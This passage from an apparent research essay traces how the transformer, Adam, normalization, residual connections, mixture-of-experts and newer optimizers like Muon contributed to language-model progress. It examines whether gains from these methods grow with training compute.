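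NIPS accepted the paper for an evening poster session, where researchers stand beside a summary of their work and answer questions. The authors talked for four hours on December 6, until they were hoarse, and a crowd was still there when security staff asked them to leave. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, came by to praise the work.

Specialists outside Google quickly recognized the transformer as an advance in their own field. Sasha Rush, who was developing open-source translation software when the paper came out, says in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that it was "obviously useful right away" for translation, but that he doesn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning. Rush wrote a widely used line-by-line guide to the design, partly because the code released with the paper was closely tied to Google's internal systems and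 very hard to read. By March 2019, university students were building transformers for homework, and *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing* (2019), a blog post about one such course, called the design perhaps the most groundbreaking deep learning result of 2017.

### GPT and BERT

By 2017, Ilya Sutskever, whose 2014 translation system did not use attention, was the chief researcher at OpenAI, then a small company. Soon after the transformer paper appeared, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work with the design. In June 2018, Radford and three co-authors released the first GPT. They kept only the decoder half of the transformer and trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books. They then briefly trained the same network further for each of several tasks, such as answering questions about a passage.

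Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It uses the encoder half, which can draw on words both before and after a given position. Its developers hid some words in a text and trained the network to fill them in. This made BERT very good at analyzing text but poorly suited to writing it.

The first GPT had about 117 million parameters, roughly half as many as the big translation model. OpenAI didn't need more resources than Google to build it. Radford and his colleagues changed the training task from translation to predicting the next word, which let the model learn from any text instead of relying on scarce pairs of matching sentences.

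Google also used the transformer to improve existing products. Polosukhin said that Google Translate began using it in 2018 and called the result a "massive improvement", NBC Chicago reported. In October 2019, Google announced that it was using BERT, a transformer model, for 10% of its English-language searches, according to Devopedia's *Transformer Neural Network Architecture*.

### Did Google fail to see it or fail to act?

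Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that he didn't think anyone at Google had realized what the transformer meant when the paper came out. Taken literally, this is wrong. Uszkoreit replies that it was clear to the authors that transformers could do "really magical things". He thinks Google could have had GPT-3 around 2019, before OpenAI released it in 2020, and that the real question is why Google did nothing with what it had seen.

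Both men have an interest in their version, since Altman's makes OpenAI look perceptive and Uszkoreit's does the same for the authors. The two men may also be talking about different people. The authors don't recall their bosses asking for many updates, and senior managers seem to have regarded the project as one more interesting piece of AI research. Google published the code and filed patents mainly for defensive purposes. That was its normal practice at the time, so it is little evidence of how Google viewed the transformer in particular, except that nobody senior thought the paper called for an exception.

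People fail to recognize an idea when they underestimate what it can do, and fail to exploit it when they estimate its potential roughly correctly but don't act, for example because acting would be expensive or would threaten an existing business. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether an accurate forecast would have changed the decision.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, described both kinds of failure in a talk at Stanford, released as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "for sure messed up" because it underinvested and didn't take the transformer as seriously as it should have. A good forecast might have corrected that failure to recognize the transformer's importance. Brin also said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. A better forecast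 wouldn't have helped much there, since the people who held back a working chatbot already knew what it could do. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, defended the delay in 2023, arguing that Google could do more once people had seen how such a system worked, and that going first might not have turned out as well.

Brin's first explanation probably applies best to 2017 and 2018, when there was no chatbot to be afraid of, and his second to the years just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. His account is somewhat more credible because he is criticizing a company he helped run, though he too was looking back after eight years. Budget records of how many chips Google assigned to large language models each year would be better evidence, but the company hasn't published them.

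Uszkoreit's claim about GPT-3 also assumes that somebody at Google would have decided to pay for it. By the standard approximation, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 14,000 times as much compute as the big translation model. Vaswani and colleagues found that bigger models were better. Their smallest version, with 28 million parameters, scored 24.5 on a set of German test sentences, and the big one, which they trained for three times as many steps, scored 26.4. They noted in half a sentence that this was expected. To justify a run thousands of times larger, somebody had to believe that the improvement would continue at scales far beyond any in the paper.

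## Adam, normalization and residual connections

The transformer already used three earlier inventions that did much to keep training stable as models grew much larger. Adam sets the size of each parameter's update, normalization keeps the values inside the network in a steady range, and residual connections carry the training signal through many layers.

### Adam's two running averages

At each training step, the computer uses a small batch of examples to estimate each parameter's gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate to decide how far to move each parameter. One rate can't suit every parameter, because a parameter tied to a rare word has a gradient of zero in most batches, while others have large, noisy gradients in every batch.

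Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on. Adam corrects this at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. It then uses the corrected values, m̂ and v̂, to move the parameter:

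change = −0.001 × m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

The numbers are the paper's default settings, and the last one only prevents division by zero. Suppose a parameter's first gradient is 4 and its second is −2.

| Step | g | m | v | m̂ | v̂ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 4 | 16 | −0.00100 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.16 | 0.01998 | 0.842 | 9.997 | −0.00027 |

In the second step the gradient changes sign, so the average gradient is smaller relative to the gradients' typical size, and Adam moves the parameter only about a quarter as far as in the first. A second parameter with gradients 1,000 times smaller, 0.004 and −0.002, would move by practically the same amounts, because the factor of 1,000 cancels out. In the first step, SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 would move the first parameter by 0.004 and the second by 0.000004.

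Kingma and Ba designed Adam to combine two existing methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, for problems with a lot of data or many parameters. In their experiments on movie reviews, described by which of 10,000 common words each contained, Adam matched AdaGrad, and both beat SGD by a large margin. On a small image-recognition network, Adam showed only "marginal improvement" over SGD with momentum, a version of SGD that averages recent gradients. An image researcher could have concluded that Adam mostly saved the trouble of setting learning rates by hand.

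### A theorem with a faulty proof

The Adam paper included a proof that the method converges on convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018) that the proof was wrong. The proof assumed that √v̂ divided by the step size never falls from one step to the next. But v is an average that gives older gradients less and less weight, so it can fall.

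Their counterexample uses a parameter whose gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. These add up to +1 per round, so the parameter should decrease. If Adam doesn't average the gradient and keeps only a tenth of the old v at each step, it ends up dividing the three gradients by about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04, which turns them into 1.05, −0.76 and −0.97. These add up to −0.68, so the parameter increases instead.

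Practice hardly changed, and a referee who had spotted the error in 2014 would have learned almost nothing from it about Adam's capability significance. The theorem had never applied to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex, as Kingma and Ba had pointed out. The default setting also keeps 99.9% of v at each step, so the influence of a large gradient fades much more slowly than in the example. In 2022, Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* that Adam settles at or near a point with zero gradient if that percentage is high enough for the problem.

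### Why language models benefit more than image networks

Adam's advantage on image networks remained doubtful for years. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) reported that Adam and similar methods often did worse than SGD on new data, and suggested that practitioners reconsider using them. On language transformers, however, SGD usually performs far worse than Adam.

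In *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2020), Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues attributed the gap between SGD and Adam to noise in the gradients. When they trained BERT, the gradient estimated from a batch was occasionally very far off, which disrupts SGD, while the errors for an image network were much closer to a normal distribution. If noise were the main cause, the gap should close when each step uses all the training data. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap Between SGD and Adam on Transformers, but Sign Descent Might Be* (2023), and the gap remained. In that setting, a much simpler method performed about as well as Adam. It moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of the parameter's averaged gradient to choose the direction.

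The follow-up, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), pointed to word frequency as the cause of Adam's advantage. A few words are very common and many are rare. Under gradient descent, the loss on rare words falls very slowly, whereas Adam makes progress on common and rare words alike. The researchers also produced this advantage on image data, by making some classes far more common than others, and even with simple linear models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the effect appeared.

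Rare words probably don't fully explain Adam's advantage over SGD. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found in *Is Your Batch Size the Problem?* (2025) that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam on language models when batches are small, even though word frequencies are just as unequal in small batches. Large developers need big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so they train under the conditions in which Adam helps most.

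In hindsight, the movie-review test was a hint that Adam would suit language. But it used a simple linear model, and nobody could have compared the two methods on language transformers in 2014, because transformers did not exist yet.

### Normalizing across a batch or within a layer

When training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers start receiving different inputs and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift and blamed it for slow training. Their remedy was to rescale the inputs to each unit of the network:

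y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that unit's inputs over the current batch of examples. The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy tested batch normalization at Google on Inception, an image-recognition network with 13.6 million parameters. They counted how many training steps the normalized network needed to reach the original's best accuracy of 72.2%.

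| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3, and by a factor of more than 14 when combined with changes that took advantage of it, such as a higher learning rate and no dropout. When the researchers raised the original network's learning rate fivefold without batch normalization, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

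The original explanation for batch normalization has held up less well than the method. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues deliberately made the inputs of normalized layers shift, and the networks still trained about as well as ordinary normalized ones. The researchers argued that the method instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move.

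Batch normalization is awkward for text because sentences differ in length and a recurrent network would need separate averages for every position. In a table with one row per example and one column per unit, batch normalization rescales each column. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed rescaling each row instead. If one example gives a layer of four units the inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, the standard deviation is 2.24, and the rescaled inputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling all four inputs would leave the rescaled values the same. Other examples don't affect the result, so the calculation works on a single sentence and is identical during training and use.

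Ba and his co-authors presented layer normalization as a way to speed up training. With it, a system that matched pictures with captions reached its best result in 60% of the time the baseline took. A network that drew handwritten digits learned almost twice as fast, though its final score barely improved. Batch normalization still worked better for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and they concluded that layer normalization helped recurrent networks most. The transformer, introduced a year later, used layer normalization without any recurrent networks.

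### A path around each layer

By 2015, researchers knew that deeper networks could recognize images better, but simply adding layers stopped working after a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training data. In principle the deeper network could always do at least as well, because its extra layers could simply copy their input. Training wasn't finding that solution. The Microsoft team therefore built copying into the design:

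y = x + F(x)

F is a group of two or three ordinary layers, and the "+ x" is the residual connection. If the best output is a copy of the input, the layers only have to learn to output zero. The connection adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic.

| Error on ImageNet photographs | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

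A similar idea had appeared seven months earlier. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, used a learned gate T(x), between 0 and 1, to mix a layer's output H(x) with its input:

y = T(x) H(x) + (1 − T(x)) x

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber trained highway networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits, while plain networks of that depth did badly. However, the 100-layer highway network fitted its training data only about as well as a plain 10-layer network. The experiment showed that very deep networks could be trained, but gave little evidence that the extra depth helped. The full-length version of the paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), also emphasized ease of training.

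The advantage of the open path is clearest in a simplified network that has one number per layer. To work out how the first layer should change, training multiplies the derivatives of all the layers after it:

plain: d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

residual: (1 + d₁) × (1 + d₂) × … × (1 + dₙ)

Suppose there are 100 layers, half with a derivative of 0.1 and half with −0.1. The plain product has a size of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first layer gets no usable signal. Residual connections add 1 to each derivative, which makes the product 1.1⁵⁰ × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Expanding such a product always gives 1 plus other terms, and the 1 is the part of the signal that passes through every layer unchanged. Residual connections don't stop the signal from growing too large, though. If all 100 derivatives were 0.1, the product would be nearly 14,000, which is one reason deep networks also need normalization.

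In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether residual connections need to pass the signal unchanged. When they did, a 110-layer network with 54 of these connections had an error of 6.61% on small photographs. Halving the signal at each connection leaves only 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, of the original, and that network failed to train properly. Networks with highway-style gates had an error of 8.70% at their best setting.

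In 2015, however, the same team had called vanishing gradients an "unlikely" cause of the trouble with plain networks, because those networks already used batch normalization and their gradients looked healthy. The calculation shows what a residual path does, but it doesn't fully explain why the 34-layer network improved so much.

### Fast adoption for a limited purpose

Other researchers soon built on these papers. Kaiming He and colleagues put batch normalization after every convolutional layer ten months after its publication, and their networks won first place in five image-recognition contests in 2015. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) accepted the covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization and proposed a variant that didn't depend on batches. Several experiments in the layer normalization paper used Adam, though Jimmy Ba had co-written both that paper and the Adam paper. Google's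 2016 translation system used residual connections, and its engineers reported that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight.

People missed the kind of importance these methods had. Three months after layer normalization came out, *Streaming Normalization* (2016) described it as a simple technique "for online and recurrent learning". That was accurate and matched how its inventors had presented it. None of the original papers predicted a general-purpose language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the Inception network that Ioffe and Szegedy used.

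The inventors hinted at some wider uses. Kaiming He and colleagues expected residual learning to work on problems other than vision. Ba, Kiros and Hinton noted that batch normalization can't be applied to "extremely large distributed models" that have to use small batches. But the inventors couldn't have extrapolated much further from theory, because they poorly understood why the methods worked. The convergence proof for Adam was wrong, the usual explanation of batch normalization is now in doubt, and He's team left for later study the question of why very deep networks without residual connections were hard to train.

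### Why testing an enabler alone understates it

An enabler is an idea whose value lies mostly in the other changes it makes possible. Testing such an idea on its own can be badly misleading, as the image-recognition results above show. Adding residual connections to the 18-layer network lowered the error by only 0.06 percentage points, and going from 18 to 34 layers without them raised it by 0.60 points, so an assessor who tested each change separately would have rejected both. Making both changes together lowered the error by 2.91 points.

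Compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness when a team changes only one component of a system. In small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of less than 2 from normalization and from the choice of optimizer. Such figures describe the benefit in one particular network, so they can't show which larger or deeper networks would have been impractical without the component.

One remedy is to test an enabler together with its complements, as the original experiments on batch normalization and residual connections did. This works for complements that already exist, such as extra layers or a higher learning rate, but nobody could test layer normalization in a transformer in 2016 because transformers did not exist yet. An assessor could instead give a higher rating to anything that makes training easier, but this would cause many false alarms. Weight normalization, normalization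 propagation, streaming normalization and batch normalization for recurrent networks all appeared around the same time as layer normalization, with similar promised benefits, and none of them became standard in large language models.

The many competing methods also suggest that normalization in general mattered more than any one version of it. If Ba and his co-authors had never published theirs, another method of stabilizing training might well have taken its place.

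### The same components in 2025 and 2026

The leading companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, so the evidence comes mainly from models they release openly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 use residual connections and RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the average. They normalize the input to each block but not the residual path. The original transformer instead normalized after the residual addition, which had made image networks perform worse in 2016 experiments by He and colleagues. OpenAI moved normalization to the block's input with GPT-2 in 2019. Language models rarely use batch normalization.

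Some researchers are looking for replacements. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, swapped the normalization layers for a simple S-shaped function and matched the results of models with normalization. Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek, in *mHC* (2025), replaced the single residual path with several paths that the network mixes at each layer. Unrestricted mixing brought back the problem of long products, so they limited it to keep the signal from growing or fading over many layers.

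Of the three techniques, Adam faces the strongest competition. Most large language models of the early 2020s used AdamW, a version of Adam that changes how training keeps parameters small. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in late 2024, treats each table of parameters as a whole. It averages recent gradients, as Adam does, and then adjusts the result so that a few directions don't dominate the update. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. Developers who use Muon typically still train some parts of the network with AdamW, including the word vectors.

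However, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists Adam among the most commonly used methods for training deep networks, and *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) still describes it as widely employed. Mathematicians are still working out when it converges, nearly twelve years after the first proof.

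## Ideas whose advantage grows with compute

A small test can understate an idea's value even when everything else it needs is available, because the compute-equivalent gain may be larger in bigger training runs. The transformer's gain over older designs seems to have grown with scale. Some training methods have given impressive results in small models but weaker ones in bigger models.

### Why the gain grows

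As developers increase training compute, a language model's loss usually falls along a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. It can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers therefore estimate the part that no model could remove, the irreducible loss, and fit the curve to the rest, the reducible loss. Suppose the reducible loss of an old and a new method falls as follows:

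old: a C^(−α)

new: b C^(−β)

C is training compute, a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one falls. With a gain of f(C), the new method needs only C/f(C) to reach the loss that the old method reaches with C:

b (C / f(C))^(−β) = a C^(−α)

Solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing with C as long as both curves keep their shape.

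In an invented example with α = 0.04, β = 0.05 and a gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the exponent of C is 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. After six such increases, at 10²³ FLOP, the gain is about 24.

| Compute C | Compute-equivalent gain | New method's reducible loss at the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.60 | 2.6% higher |
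| 10¹⁶ | 0.95 | 0.3% higher |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 | 2.0% lower |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.8 | 6.4% lower |
| 10²¹ | 9.5 | 10.6% lower |
| 10²³ | 24 | 14.7% lower |

A team that tested the new method at 10¹⁵ FLOP would find that it needed two-thirds more compute than the old one, and would probably drop it. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the two losses differ by only 2%, which a slightly better learning rate for the old method could hide. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) notes that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute.

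(C here is the old method's compute. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's compute instead, which changes the power to β/α − 1, or 0.25 in the example, so the same two curves produce a faster-growing gain.)

### Where 22,000-fold progress came from

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which ideas had produced that gain.

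The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and retuned the learning rate. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
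| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer version of the nonlinear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains didn't multiply together, although most estimates of algorithmic progress assume they do. Multiplying the results of separate tests gives a factor of 3.55 for going back to 2017-style components in four places at once, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured one was 7.9. Including other researchers' rough estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts raised the total to about 76, still almost 300 times too small.

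The team then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the gain in the formula above grows as C^0.28, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. This fits the two gaps they measured directly, which were 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. By the fitted curve, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to get from the first loss to the second, so the gap should grow by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6, which is close to the measured 3.7.

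Extending the curves gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also varies with scale. Everything else the team counted, including mixture-of-experts, contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. The team compared the gains by their logarithms because gains multiply, and on that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 between this total and the 22,000 remains unexplained.

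### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest of these transformers had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure is for about 65,000 times that much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held throughout these tests. An earlier version of the study, summarized in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put their share at 91% and extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

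The LSTM had a single layer. The researchers also tried two layers and got worse results at every size, so the choice was fair for small models, but less clearly so for large ones. Google's engineers had stacked eight LSTM layers by 2016 using residual connections, and a network like that might have a better exponent than the one measured here. Hundreds of teams have also worked out how to scale transformers, while almost nobody has done this for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Both problems would make the transformer's advantage look larger than it is.

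Earlier findings conflict on whether a network's design affects the scaling exponent. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modeling. But researchers working on translation and other tasks found similar exponents for different designs, and many theorists think the exponent depends mainly on the data.

The most detailed reply, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), argues that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate how much scale matters. It cites two papers in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. The estimated benefit is a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. These estimates are hard to reconcile because the larger one applies to a smaller training run, but either would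 make mixture-of-experts count as scale-dependent. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent and leave the question to a separate study.

### Vision transformers

In one example from image recognition, the new method was visibly worse at small scale. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues removed nearly all of this built-in structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave the resulting sequence to an ordinary transformer. A picture 224 pixels wide and high became a sequence of 196 "words".

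When trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. It had to learn from examples what the convolutional design had built in. When both were trained on about 300 million pictures, the best vision transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network, and needed about a quarter of the training time on Google's chips.

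Google owned the dataset of 300 million images, so most researchers elsewhere could have run only the experiment in which the transformer performed worse. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the paper, had written in 2017 that the transformer team was already working on images.

The small-scale result understated the design, partly because the dataset was too small and partly because the usual training settings didn't suit it. Two months later, researchers at Facebook got competitive results from vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone. They distorted the training pictures more heavily and, in their best models, used a convolutional network as a teacher.

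### Mixture-of-experts

Noam Shazeer led another Google project shortly before he joined the transformer team. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes a layer made up of many small networks, called experts, and a gate that decides which of them to use:

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the gate gives it. The gate sets nearly all the weights to zero, so the computer can skip the experts with zero weight. A layer with 4,096 experts that uses four of them for each word stores the parameters of all 4,096 but needs little more arithmetic than a layer with four. Ordinary "dense" networks use every parameter for every word.

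Shazeer and his colleagues compared mixture-of-experts networks with others that used the same amount of computation per word. When trained on about a billion words, a network with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than its counterpart. When trained on 100 billion words of news, a network with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity. The extra text may explain only part of the difference, because the second network also had 16 times as many experts. But a network can't make much use of tens of billions of parameters without a lot of training text.

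The 2017 mixture-of-experts layer sat between LSTM layers because the transformer was not published until five months later. It was awkward to train because the gate tended to keep selecting the same few experts, and awkward to run because the experts had to be spread over many chips. Google combined the idea with transformers in 2020, and many of the strongest openly released models now use it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion for each token, and the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models has 117 billion and uses about 5 billion.

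The paper also reported strong results in translation, so a reader in 2017 could see that the method worked. It was harder to judge whether anyone would train language models on enough text, with enough chips, to make a trillion parameters worthwhile.

### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

An optimizer turns gradients into parameter updates. Researchers have proposed dozens of new ones since Adam, often reporting that theirs trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned each optimizer's settings separately, and compared only finished runs because the ranking often changed late in training.

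Many of the large reported gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No other optimizer tested was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, such as Muon, fell from as much as 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times in the largest. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks. The fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though the team trained no models above 1.2 billion.

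Qiu and colleagues dispute the downward trend. They argue that developers must adjust both the learning rate and the weight decay (which continually shrinks parameters toward zero) as a model gets wider, and that the right adjustments differ between optimizers. With their rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With rules suited to AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient at the largest size, similar to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

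This criticism seems at least partly right. The 2025 study had adjusted only Muon's learning rate for larger models, and at 1.2 billion parameters it had checked its predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Several of the same researchers then proposed a remedy in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which fixed the overall magnitude of the values in each parameter table instead of controlling it through weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more data than this modified Muon to reach the same loss, but only about 10% more than ordinary Muon. The modified Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

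Other groups have tried to settle the matter by comparing exponents. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found an exponent of about 0.05 for all three optimizers it compares, and found that Muon needs 1.55 times less compute than AdamW. Equal exponents would mean a constant gain. But in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) found that exponents are hard to estimate when researchers fit a separate curve in model size and data for each optimizer. Very different combinations of height and exponent matched the same runs almost equally well, even with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Volkova and colleagues recommend giving all optimizers the same exponents, which makes the estimates much steadier. However, such a fit cannot detect a growing advantage, because it rules out one optimizer having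 a steeper curve than another.

Whether Muon has an advantage over AdamW also depends on what is measured. In the small-scale tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models at equal training time because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the time. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Li, Gai and colleagues found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter.

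*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the very large models GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as trained with Muon. A company is unlikely to risk such an expensive run on a method that it expects to perform worse, so this is some evidence that Muon's benefit persists at scale, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

### What a small experiment can reveal

One small run can show that a method trains and can reveal a very large difference in performance. But it measures the gain at only one scale, so it can't show whether the gain would grow or shrink with more compute. Relying on such runs leads researchers to overlook ideas like the vision transformer and to overrate methods whose advantage fades as compute grows.

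Repeating the test at several sizes is more informative, and the trend can matter more than which method does better at any one size. In the invented example, the new method loses at both 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP, but its deficit shrinks from 40% to about 5%, which is a reason to try a larger run. The comparison is useful only if the researchers tune both methods equally well at every size, because unequal tuning can easily create or hide a trend, as the optimizer dispute shows.

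Even with careful tuning, small errors in the exponent can greatly change long extrapolations. If the exponent of 0.05 in the example were off by up to 5% in either direction, the predicted gain at 10²³ FLOP could be anywhere from 13 to 40. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from component changes since 2017 as independent of scale because the old and new transformers had similar exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. But if that small difference were real, it would nearly double the gain over a millionfold increase in compute.

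An idea whose value doesn't show in small tests may become obvious as compute grows. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, by 2026 even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. On this view, growing compute makes research restrictions less effective, because noticing what works takes less insight. A firm cap on the size of training runs would have the opposite effect, and Forethought concludes that it would reduce the need to restrict research. How far this holds depends on where the cap is set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement would set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the level at which the transformer's estimated gain was already in the hundreds, so the cap would mainly hide ideas whose value shows only in even larger runs.

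## Scaling laws: how a measurement became a plan for building models

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, amount of training data or compute. The curves used to compare LSTMs with transformers are scaling laws. By fitting one to a single design, developers can estimate how much better a larger model would be before they pay to train it. Measuring scaling laws produces no new way to train a model, but the measurements OpenAI published in January 2020 helped make the case for GPT-3.

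### Predicting a loss before training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a separate formula for each resource:

parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

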